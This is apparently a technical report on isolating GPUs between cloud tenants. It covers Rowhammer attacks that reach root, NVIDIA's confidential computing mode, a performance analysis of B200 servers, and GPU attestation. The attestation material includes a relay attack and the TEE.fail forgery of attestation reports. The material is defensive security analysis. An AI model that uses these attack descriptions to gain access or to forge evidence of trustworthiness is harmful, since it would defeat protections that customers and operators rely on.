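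These results don't prove that the other cards are safe. Those cards may have countermeasures that nobody has yet learned to evade, and GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

Newer hardware limits some of the damage. The A100 and later server GPUs can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so other programs keep running. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips also have built-in error correction, but researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5 main memory. Bit-flip attacks work on the RTX A6000 and may be possible on the H100, though nobody has demonstrated one there.

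### What each kind of grant exposes

| How the tenant gets the GPU | Demonstrated | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| host driver | an ordinary program becomes root on the host and reads other programs' GPU data | the same attack works from a container, including one in gVisor |
| guest driver with passthrough | bit flips on GPUs in rented virtual machines | the attacker can become root in the guest but not on the host |
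| vGPU | no attack | a tenant could reach other tenants' GPU memory if the card is vulnerable |
| MIG | no attack | separate memory slices make direct flips in a neighbour's data unlikely |

Device rules and ioctl filters are unlikely to stop these attacks on the host driver. The attacking program opens memory rows by reading GPU memory, which every CUDA program has to do, and prepares the page tables with ordinary CUDA memory functions. gVisor's nvproxy has to allow both. None of the four teams reports a test with gVisor, so some versions of the attack could still fail because they need a feature gVisor lacks.

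With passthrough, the driver that trusts the GPU's messages runs in the guest's kernel. The IOMMU usually lets the GPU access all of the guest's memory, so an attacker may not need the driver's flaw to become root in the guest. To reach the host, the attacker would need another vulnerability, for example in the virtual machine monitor. The attacker could still use up the card's spare memory rows, and that damage would remain for the next customer.

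The GPUBreach researchers say that their attack doesn't work when several vGPUs take turns on one GPU, because unified memory is then off. This is weak reassurance, since Hu and colleagues attacked the GPU's default 2 MB pages without unified memory, and GPUThor's attack on ECC also targets 2 MB pages. It's unclear whether the hardware would reject a corrupted page-table entry that points outside the tenant's own fixed block of memory. If it wouldn't, the fixed blocks would not protect other tenants.

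The same uncertainty applies to MIG, which the GPUBreach paper lists as "unknown". Each instance has its own memory controllers, so one tenant's rows are probably not next to another's. But an attacker who corrupts their own page table doesn't need to flip a neighbour's bits directly. For now, the main protection is that most GPUs with MIG use HBM.

### NVIDIA's guidance

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring the GPU's error reports and restricting untrusted workloads.

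On an A6000, using ECC and the IOMMU together blocks every demonstrated route to root on the host, except through a rare triple-bit error. GPUBreach found that two cloud providers left ECC off by default on cards of this kind, which may be because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Their tenants may not be able to turn it on.

Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress, because the attacker usually causes many correctable errors before finding a useful one. An operator who waits for an uncorrectable error may miss the attack, since a triple flip doesn't cause one. The count of corrected errors also becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so the attack may still be running after the counter stops rising.

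The advice to restrict untrusted workloads is hardest to follow for a platform whose business is running them. If the platform has Ampere cards with GDDR6, the safest way to follow the advice is to give each card to one tenant through passthrough, so that a successful attack stays in that tenant's virtual machine. A lasting fix needs changes from NVIDIA and the memory makers. The researchers suggest keeping page tables away from user data, adding integrity checks to page tables, and making memory chips count how often each row is opened.

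## Confidential-computing GPUs

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode (CC mode) is designed to stop the cloud provider's administrators, hypervisor and host operating system from reading or altering the customer's code, data and model. Device rules, driver filters and the IOMMU, by contrast, protect the host from the workload. NVIDIA introduced CC mode with the Hopper generation and continued it with Blackwell.

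A GPU can't provide this protection alone, because the program's data starts in main memory. The customer's workload must therefore run in a confidential VM, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends the SEV-SNP version of SEV because it also protects memory from alteration. The operator assigns the GPU to the confidential VM by passthrough.

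With ordinary passthrough, the GPU can usually reach all of the guest's memory. In CC mode, the CPU keeps the GPU out of the guest's private memory, and the IOMMU lets the GPU reach only pages that the guest has marked as shared. The host can read those pages too, so the guest has to encrypt anything before putting it there.

CC mode doesn't guarantee that the workload will run. The host can still cut off the network or the power, and NVIDIA excludes such denial-of-service attacks from its threat model, along with sophisticated physical attacks. CC mode also prevents the operator of a platform that runs untrusted agents from inspecting what an agent is doing in the workload's memory, so the operator has to rely on other controls, such as network rules.

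### Copying data through a bounce buffer

Suppose that the program that adds two lists of numbers runs in a confidential VM with one H100. The data takes this route:

1. The GPU starts in CC mode and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the guest and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic.
2. The customer verifies the GPU, and the driver then accepts work.
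3. The program asks to copy a list to the GPU. The driver encrypts the list and puts the result in a bounce buffer, a staging area in the guest's shared memory.
4. One of the GPU's copy engines reads the bounce buffer by DMA over PCIe. Anyone who watches the buffer or the connection sees only encrypted data.
5. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it to the compute protected region, a part of GPU memory that the host can't access.
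6. The GPU kernel adds the numbers. While it works on protected data, the hardware blocks it from memory outside the region.
7. A copy engine encrypts the sums and puts them in a bounce buffer. The driver checks them and decrypts them into the guest's private memory.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, uses a 256-bit key and adds a tag to each message. If someone changes the message, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Each message uses a new 96-bit counter value, so sending the same data twice produces different encrypted data. The sender and receiver keep their own counts, so the receiver rejects a valid message that an attacker has recorded and sent again later.

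Most CUDA programs run unchanged in CC mode, but NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver 580 list features that don't work. A program can't pin its own main memory for the GPU. Multi-Process Service isn't supported, and neither is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with GPU memory. Unified memory still works because the driver moves its pages through bounce buffers.

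NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks. Developers can turn them back on with a special mode, but a GPU in that mode fails verification.

### Direct access with TDISP and IDE

The bounce buffer adds a copy and an encryption step on the CPU to every transfer. Two PCIe standards would remove both. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential VM checks a device and admits it to the VM's trusted environment. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects changes to it. Once the VM has admitted the GPU, it can read and write the VM's private memory directly, though the IOMMU still limits which pages the GPU can reach.

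| | Bounce buffer | TDISP and IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the GPU reads the guest's data | shared memory | private memory |
| What encrypts the data on the CPU side | the driver, in software | the PCIe hardware |
| Extra copy in main memory | yes | no |
| Hardware needed | a CPU with TDX or SEV and a GPU with CC mode | a CPU and GPU that support both standards, and any PCIe switch between them must support IDE |

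NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as "the first TEE-I/O capable GPU". TEE-I/O is a general name for this kind of direct access. Nertney and Mandakolathur are inconsistent about whether customers can use it yet. They describe it in one place as an alternative to bounce buffers, given compatible hardware and software, and in another as a future option.

Later evidence shows that shipping software still uses bounce buffers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver that list only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the kernel's first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. In June 2026, Tinfoil, a company that offers confidential AI services, was still waiting for Linux and other software to support direct access (Tinfoil,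 2026).

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | encrypted, through bounce buffers | encrypted, through bounce buffers; hardware designed for direct access | unconfirmed |
| NVLink | not encrypted | encrypted in hardware | encrypted across a rack, according to the trade press |
| GPU memory | access blocked, contents not encrypted | access blocked; NVIDIA lists no encryption | unconfirmed |
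| GPUs per confidential VM | one, or all eight in Protected PCIe mode | one to eight with newer drivers | unconfirmed |
| MIG in CC mode | no documented support | no documented support | unconfirmed |

NVIDIA described multi-GPU support on Blackwell before releasing it. The August 2025 white paper covered confidential VMs with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes listed a temporary limit of one GPU per VM. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA has since added multi-GPU passthrough on the newer B300 to its reference design for confidential containers, which uses Kata Containers.

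Sources disagree about whether CC mode encrypts the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data stays encrypted there, but they didn't test this claim. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them. NVIDIA lists encryption between the GPU and its memory chips for one card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, but not for the H100 or B200.

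The H100 and B200 most likely block outside access to their memory instead of encrypting it. The white paper mentions keys for "GPU memories" in passing but doesn't describe memory encryption for either GPU. The difference from the RTX PRO 6000 also makes sense physically, because the H100's and B200's memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection. The RTX PRO 6000 uses external memory chips, whose connections are easier to reach.

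Similarly, NVIDIA hasn't documented support for MIG in CC mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur define the supported modes as passing entire GPUs through to virtual machines, which don't share them, and NVIDIA's release notes don't list MIG as a CC feature. *Behind Bars* also reports having no driver that supported both. NVIDIA may add the combination, since it has applied for a patent on confidential computing with several instances per GPU. Until NVIDIA documents it, customers should be suspicious of any "confidential" MIG instance and check the offer against NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and CC mode.

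Less is certain about Rubin. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents it as the third generation of confidential computing, with performance comparable to unencrypted models. VentureBeat describes its protection as rack-scale encryption. Deployment documents are still needed to establish which connections and memory the GPU encrypts.

On the same page, NVIDIA advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" for companies that build frontier models. Bare metal usually means renting a whole machine without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA's one-line description says the product protects models and data in clouds and company data centres, but not how. The CC modes in NVIDIA's 2025 documents all need a confidential VM, so a customer shouldn't assume that a bare-metal server has the same protection without knowing what keeps the provider out.

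### Protected PCIe mode

Many models need more memory than one H100 has. For these, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight Hopper GPUs in a server and their four NVSwitches to one confidential VM. The mode doesn't support smaller groups of GPUs. NVIDIA made it generally available with CUDA 12.8 and driver 570.

The GPUs still exchange data with the CPU through encrypted bounce buffers, but they exchange data with each other over NVLink in plaintext. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption for performance reasons. The omission is less serious than it would be on a shared server, because other tenants have no access to the switches. However, an attacker who can intercept traffic on the links or in the switches could read or alter anything the GPUs exchange, which can include parts of a model's intermediate results. Blackwell is therefore the better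 choice for a customer who needs protection from someone with physical access to the server.

Protected PCIe mode also can't replace its encryption keys while the VM is running, so an attacker on the host can collect a large amount of data encrypted with the same keys. If a GPU uses up all its counter values, transfers fail and the application crashes. The customer has to restart the VM to get new keys, so NVIDIA advises against using one set of keys for too long.

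### What a malicious host can still see

NVIDIA claims in its white paper that the GPU encrypts every request and response that enters or leaves it. Gu and colleagues tested this claim on an H100 in a confidential VM with AMD SEV-SNP, using drivers 550.54.15 and 570.86.15. They assumed an attacker who controls the host, which CC mode is supposed to protect against.

The researchers first tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read all 16 MB of the GPU's main register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. Without CC mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With CC mode on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned a non-zero value. The firewall therefore hides nearly everything, but NVIDIA hasn't published what the remaining registers contain, and the researchers asked the company why those registers need to stay visible.

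They then examined the different routes that data takes between the guest and the GPU:

| Traffic | What remains exposed | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| driver commands to the GPU's control processor | message headers and queue positions | identify some commands; reorder, repeat or drop them |
| memory transfers by the control processor | timing | distinguish 4,096-byte transfers from those of 256 bytes or less |
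| reports of GPU memory faults | a pointer that moves with each new report | learn that a fault has occurred |
| unified memory | queue positions and completion signals of the set-up channel | disrupt its work, although signatures protect the commands |
| clearing of GPU memory | commands and completion signals | watch the clearing; falsify signals that it has finished |
| CUDA data and launches | unknown, because the software is closed | unknown |

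These findings contradict the claim that everything is encrypted, but the researchers didn't break CC mode. The contents of driver commands were encrypted, and the researchers didn't recover any prompts, model weights or other user data. They inferred most of the possible manipulations from the design and didn't develop them into working attacks. The false completion signals deserve the most attention, because a driver that wrongly treated memory as cleared might reuse it too early.

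The gap in the last row also matters because prompts and model weights travel by that route, and outsiders can't easily check NVIDIA's closed CUDA software. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the software requested and when it called an encryption library, but they had to infer the rest.

They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper records no reply or fix. They recommend encrypting the headers, queue positions and signals as well as the contents, and making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays.

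CC mode also depends on the CPU's protection. The confidential VM holds the data before it goes to the GPU, and its driver holds the keys, so an attacker who breaks into the VM doesn't need to attack the GPU. Researchers have found several flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, so customers need the CPU maker's updates as well as NVIDIA's.

### Performance on the B200

Asad and Grunseid measured the performance overhead of CC mode on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from a finding of low overhead. But they also published their unfavourable results, and their method was sound. They ran each workload twice on the same machine and disks, once in a confidential VM with CC mode and once without either protection.

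| Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| one GPU, standard version of the SGLang model server | 34% to 39% |
| one GPU, SGLang with patches for CC mode | median 1.2%, worst case 6.5%, over ten combinations of input and output length |
| four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| eight GPUs, training with 16-bit numbers | about 10% to 13% |
| eight GPUs, training with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

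Their headline figure for the performance loss in tuned inference (running a trained model) is 1% to 3%. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* similarly claims that CC mode keeps 98% of normal performance. Both figures are credible for a well-configured server that produces long answers, but a customer who installs standard software may lose a third of the throughput.

Calculations on the GPU run at nearly full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs.

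### A worked decode step

In each decode step, a language model adds one token to every answer in its batch, and the CPU launches many GPU kernels to do this. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential computing off and 15.7 with it on. They attribute the delay to encrypted commands sent to the GPU's control processor. Gu and colleagues suspect that CUDA submits work through a different security processor, so the cause of the delay is less certain than the measurement.

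To see what this does to a whole step, Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a small language model with 36 layers and a batch of eight. Each step has about 181 launches, which gives a simple estimate of the extra time:

181 × 12 microseconds = 2,172 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds

The measured difference was larger:

6,358 − 2,644 = 3,714 microseconds, or about 3.7 milliseconds

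Asad and Grunseid don't explain the missing 1.5 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch when all eight GPUs were set up for CC mode. The difference in the test program works out to about 20.5 microseconds per launch. Copying the chosen token back to the CPU probably doesn't explain the missing time, because it took only 5.3 microseconds in a smaller version of the test.

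A CUDA graph removes most of the cost. It records a series of GPU kernels in advance, so the program can submit them all at once instead of paying the delay for each one:

| | CC mode off | CC mode on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate launches | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 3,714 microseconds |
| one CUDA graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 89 microseconds |

The graph eliminated about 98% of the extra time, but real model servers don't usually put a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a widely used server, splits the graph at every attention layer, so it still makes about 185 submissions per step. With a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch of eight, CC mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The 2.28-millisecond difference is close to 185 × 12 microseconds, so the simple estimate works better here than in the test program. The extra time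 is roughly fixed for each step, so it matters less with larger batches, whose steps take longer. Asad and Grunseid project an overhead of about 15% at typical production sizes, but they didn't measure it.

The large loss in standard SGLang has another cause. The server normally copies new tokens to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. CC mode makes the server wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. In the busiest test, this cut GPU utilisation from 74% to 57%. The patches move the copy to a separate worker thread so that the GPU can start the next step during the copy again. In June 2026, the main model servers didn't yet include this change as standard.

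### Loading models and connecting GPUs

CC mode slows bulk transfers from main memory to the GPU. One test measured 51.6 GB per second without CC mode and 3.5 with it, while another reached about 10 GB per second with CC mode on. At those speeds, loading a 100 GB model would take about 2 seconds without CC mode and 10 to 29 seconds with it. The slowdown matters little for a server that loads a model once and runs it all day, but it matters much more for one that keeps part of the model in main memory and fetches it repeatedly, so Asad and Grunseid advise keeping everything on the GPU.

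With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds a cost that software can't remove. It reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on a model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the cost fell as the answers grew longer:

| Output length | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
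| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Each row comes from a single run, with an uncertainty of about two percentage points. Repeated runs at 2,048 tokens gave a more reliable figure of about 3%.

An operator can reduce the encryption overhead by splitting a model across fewer GPUs. With four GPUs instead of eight, MiniMax-M2.7 kept about 94% of its throughput in CC mode, and the overhead fell by about half.

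CC mode slows training more because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. In one test with a 41-billion-parameter model, it lengthened a step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. With 8-bit numbers, the calculations finish sooner but the GPUs still exchange much of the same data, so encryption takes up a larger share of the step. Asad and Grunseid therefore recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training on eight GPUs. They didn't test training across several servers, where the slowdown could be greater because CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, forcing data through the CPUs on its way to the network.

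## Attestation and the release of secrets

A customer who rents a confidential VM with a GPU can't see whether the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs or whether CC mode is on, and doesn't trust the host to report these things. Attestation instead relies on evidence that the hardware signs. A verifier, which may be the customer's own software or an outside service, checks this evidence before the customer sends any secrets.

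### One exchange with the GPU

The NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* and *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, describe much the same exchange:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and sends it to the confidential VM.
2. Software in the VM passes the nonce to NVIDIA's driver, which asks the GPU for its measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes.
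3. The GPU signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce.
4. The VM sends the verifier this report and the GPU's certificates.
5. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
6. It checks the report's signature and compares the nonce with the one it sent.
7. It compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA has published for that firmware.

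The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets a device prove its identity, report measurements and set up an encrypted session. The signature on the GPU's attestation report ultimately depends on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes to software, firmware or the host. The signature shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU produced the report, and the nonce, a number used only once, shows that the report is new.

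NVIDIA's revocation service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier includes a separate nonce in its OCSP request, so the host can't substitute a response from before NVIDIA revoked a certificate.

The expected measurements come from reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware release. A GPU needs two, one for the VBIOS, which is the firmware in its flash memory, and one for the driver release. For example, the IETF, an internet standards body, lists a manifest named `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05` for driver 535.104.05 on the Hopper chip. The verifier also checks each manifest's signature and certificates, because a host that could supply its own manifest could make any firmware look correct.

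*EnclaveX* says the exchange lets a customer verify that a Hopper GPU is running in CC mode. However, the results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include secure boot and debugging but have no separate entry for CC mode, and NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software implies that a GPU can also be attested with CC mode off. It's therefore safer for software in the VM to check the mode with the driver too, and for the customer to trust the result only after verifying the VM.

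In CC mode, a GPU that has passed attestation accepts work only after the user or the platform's management software marks it as ready with an `nvidia-smi` command. The command in NVIDIA's guide doesn't take an attestation result as input, so it can't replace the verifier's decision about whether to release secrets.

### Remote and local verification

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) can check a GPU's report for the customer. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, it fetches the manifests, checks for revoked certificates, compares the measurements, and returns a signed token that the customer's software can verify. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service says that NRAS itself runs in an attested enclave and that NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. This collection may matter to customers who want to keep their use of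 particular machines private.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares NRAS with two alternatives:

| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | NVIDIA's cloud service | software on the customer's machine | a system at the customer's site |
| Manifests and revocation data | NVIDIA's cloud | fetched from NVIDIA's cloud | cached at the customer's site |
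| Dependence on the network | high | medium | low |
| NVIDIA's security rating | highest | high | high |

Trust Outpost is for organisations that have no internet connection or must keep data on their own premises, and it requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

Anyone who altered the VM could also have altered a local verifier running inside it, so an outside customer can rely on the verifier's result only after checking the VM in some other way. Running the verifier on a separate machine that the customer controls avoids this problem.

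All three options still depend on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, issues its certificates and publishes the expected measurements. In the forum thread, a developer asked how to reproduce those measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't offer a way. CENSUS, a security company, tested attestation on early Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100s and found that the main steps worked as expected. The test is evidence that the protocol works, but not that NVIDIA's reference values describe good firmware.

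### Why a GPU's report is not enough

The developer in the forum thread had altered NVIDIA's kernel driver and was surprised that attestation still passed. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver. This is a serious gap if the customer checks only the GPU, because the kernel driver holds the session's encryption keys and an altered one could leak them to the host.

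The verifier therefore needs evidence about the VM as well. With TDX and SEV-SNP, the CPU signs a report (a "quote" in TDX) that contains measurements of what the VM booted. The customer compares these with the measurements of its approved guest image, which includes the kernel driver. If the driver is on a disk that the boot measurements don't cover, Linux features such as dm-verity can extend the check to that disk.

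Both reports can be genuine and still come from hardware that isn't working together. The simplest failure is a relay. Suppose that a dishonest operator runs the customer's workload on machine A, which has no GPU in CC mode, and can also use machine B, which has a genuine H100 in CC mode:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to machine A.
2. Software on A forwards it to B.
3. B's GPU signs a report with this nonce and the correct measurements.
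4. A presents the report as its own.

The GPU's report passes every check because the nonce shows when the GPU signed the report, but not which machine is using the GPU. If the customer then releases the model's key, the model runs unprotected on machine A.

The verifier has to confirm that the VM it has checked holds the encrypted session with the GPU that signed the report. NVIDIA's report doesn't prove this, because it isn't tied to a particular VM, as Goodin explained in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Software in the VM can link the VM to the GPU instead. It gets the report from the GPU its driver has a session with, and creates a new encryption key pair. It then hashes the GPU's report, the verifier's nonce and the new public key together, and puts the hash in a field of the CPU's report reserved for the VM's own data, so that the CPU's signature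 covers all three.

This works only if the customer has verified the software that does it. Approved software won't forward the nonce to machine B, and the host can't change the software without changing the CPU's measurements. The host could still redirect the VM's connection to the distant GPU. But if the driver authenticates that GPU when it sets up the session, the host can't read the traffic and so gains little from the redirection.

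Intel likewise says that trust in a confidential GPU depends on the CPU's protection. Its Intel Trust Authority service can check both reports, either sending the GPU's evidence to NRAS or using a local verifier. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard with authors from Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft, proposes a common format for the combined result. A combined result is easier to use than two separate ones, but a customer still needs to know how the service rules out a relay.

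Hardware could provide a stronger connection once software supports direct access over encrypted PCIe. Ferron-Jones and Middleton's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration* describes Intel's framework for this, TDX Connect, which binds the CPU's protected environment to the device's.

### Releasing the key to a model

A company that runs its own model on someone else's server wants to keep the weights from the server's operator. It can encrypt the weights and leave the key with a key broker, a server that gives secrets only to VMs that pass its checks. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers uses a broker called Trustee, which has to run in an environment the company trusts. A key release could work as follows:

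1. The company encrypts the weights, stores them with the cloud provider and gives the key to the broker.
2. It registers the hash of the approved guest image with the broker. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires this before the broker may release production keys.
3. The VM starts without the key and requests it. The broker replies with a nonce.
4. The VM returns the CPU's report, the GPU's report and its new public key, connected as described above.
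5. The broker checks the VM's evidence and sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS.
6. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the VM's public key and sends it. The host can copy this message but can't decrypt it.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory, and the driver sends them to the GPU through the encrypted bounce buffer.

A server with several GPUs needs a passing report from each one, and from each NVSwitch if the VM also controls the switches. Otherwise, a model spread across eight GPUs could send data to an unchecked GPU. NVIDIA's template also requires every GPU on the machine to be in CC mode.

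The company can write its rules for NVIDIA's evidence in Rego, a policy language, according to NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*. The first seven rows of the example below use results from NVIDIA's verifier, and the others come from the VM's evidence. The operator has altered NVIDIA's kernel driver in the VM that sent report 2.

| Check | Required value | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonce in the GPU's report matches | true | true | true |
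| GPU report's signature verified | true | true | true |
| status of the GPU's certificates | valid | valid | valid |
| GPU measurements match the manifests | success | success | success |
| secure boot | true | true | true |
| GPU debugging | disabled | disabled | disabled |
| driver version | 595 or later | 595.71.05 | 595.71.05 |
| guest image matches the registered hash | yes | yes | **no** |
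| CPU's report covers the GPU's report, nonce and public key | yes | yes | yes |
| CC mode, according to the guest's driver | on | on | on |
| **Decision** | | **release the key** | **withhold the key** |

All the GPU checks pass for report 2, as they did for the developer in the forum. The last two checks also pass, but their results can't be trusted because they depend on software in a VM that failed the image check. A broker that required only most of the checks to pass would release the key to the operator.

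The policy needs a minimum driver version because NVIDIA also publishes manifests for old releases. An old driver with a known flaw can match its manifest, at least until NVIDIA revokes the manifest's certificate.

Attestation can fail even when there has been no attack. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation on Google's machines may fail with a mismatch in measurement 9, and that Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Google's workaround involves stopping the VM completely. Telling the broker to ignore that measurement instead would be a mistake, because an attacker could then change whatever it covers undetected.

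### Flaws that attestation can't detect

Attestation shows that a machine started with particular code, but the code may still be unsafe. If an approved model server has a bug that sends one user's prompts to another, its hash will still match. The same applies to firmware, because NVIDIA's manifests describe the firmware as released, including any flaws NVIDIA hadn't found. The company therefore has to review an image before registering it, or trust someone who has.

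Boot measurements also don't cover everything that happens after startup. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". If an attacker takes over the VM an hour later through a flaw in the model server, the VM already has the key. The company that releases the keys can require new attestation reports at regular intervals and refuse further keys, but it can't take back weights that the attacker has copied.

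### TEE.fail

An attacker with physical access to a server may also be able to extract the CPU's attestation key and use it to forge the evidence about the VM. Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC demonstrated this in October 2025 in *TEE.fail*, using a device that sits between a server's DDR5 memory and the motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

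The attack works because these CPUs use deterministic encryption for main memory. A value written twice to the same place produces the same encrypted data, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the encryption key. By watching a single signing operation on a machine with Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate", the researchers worked out an Intel key that certifies other attestation keys. With that key, they could sign false reports for TDX, and for SGX, Intel's protection for individual programs, on any CPU.

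| Target | What the researchers demonstrated | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX and SGX | extraction of a certification key, and forged reports | physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope |
| NVIDIA Confidential Computing | use of another computer's GPU report as their own | physical controls and protections such as TDX reduce the risk |
| AMD SEV-SNP | extraction of signing keys from a program in a confidential VM | out of scope, with no mitigations planned |

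The NVIDIA result shows the relay failure in practice. The researchers attacked two applications, a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, both built on dstack, a toolkit for confidential containers. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. The researchers used a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, and a forged TDX report hid the fact that no protected VM was using that GPU. Goodin attributes the failure of all three vendors' protections to deterministic encryption, which is misleading for NVIDIA because the researchers didn't extract a GPU's key or read its protected memory.

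The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and control of the host's kernel. An operator has both, and a technician working with someone who has broken into the host might too. Goodin reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The researchers tested copies of the services, not the live networks.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also refers to its published threat model. These replies match what the companies had documented, but a customer might reasonably have expected more. Goodin found that NVIDIA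 had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

In a reply quoted by Goodin, NVIDIA lists TDX among the controls that reduce the risk, but the attack on GPU attestation relied on forged TDX evidence. Only NVIDIA's point about physical security still holds. Its exclusion of "sophisticated" physical attacks is hard to apply when a hobbyist can build the equipment.

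Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from hardware in known places. Chuang and colleagues suggest listing individual CPUs in physically secure locations and refusing secrets to all others. A customer could do the same for GPUs, because NVIDIA's results include a unique identifier for each one. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) proposes a way for a VM to prove that it runs in a particular provider's data centre, and reports tests of it on Google Cloud servers with TDX.

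These measures make it harder for a stranger to pass off their own machine as one in a trusted data centre. But the company that runs the data centre could still attack its own servers, and Goodin notes that a government might be able to order it to do so.

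## Allocating GPUs on demand and choosing an isolation level

A platform with many tenants grants and reclaims GPUs all day, and Kubernetes automates much of this work. Suppose that a team wants a `3g.40gb` MIG instance of an H100 for a small language model. With Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), the newer of Kubernetes' two systems for allocating devices, the grant goes through these steps:

1. The team submits a pod and a claim, which describes the device it needs. The platform checks whether the team may have that kind of device.
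2. The scheduler compares the claim with the devices that each machine has advertised, and reserves one that matches.
3. The kubelet, Kubernetes' own program on each machine, asks NVIDIA's plugin to prepare the device. The plugin may have to create a MIG instance or, for a virtual machine, move a GPU to `vfio-pci`.
4. The plugin writes a CDI specification, and the container runtime starts the container with the device.
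5. The program uses the GPU.
6. The program finishes, or the operator ends it.
7. The operator makes sure that none of the team's data remains on the GPU.
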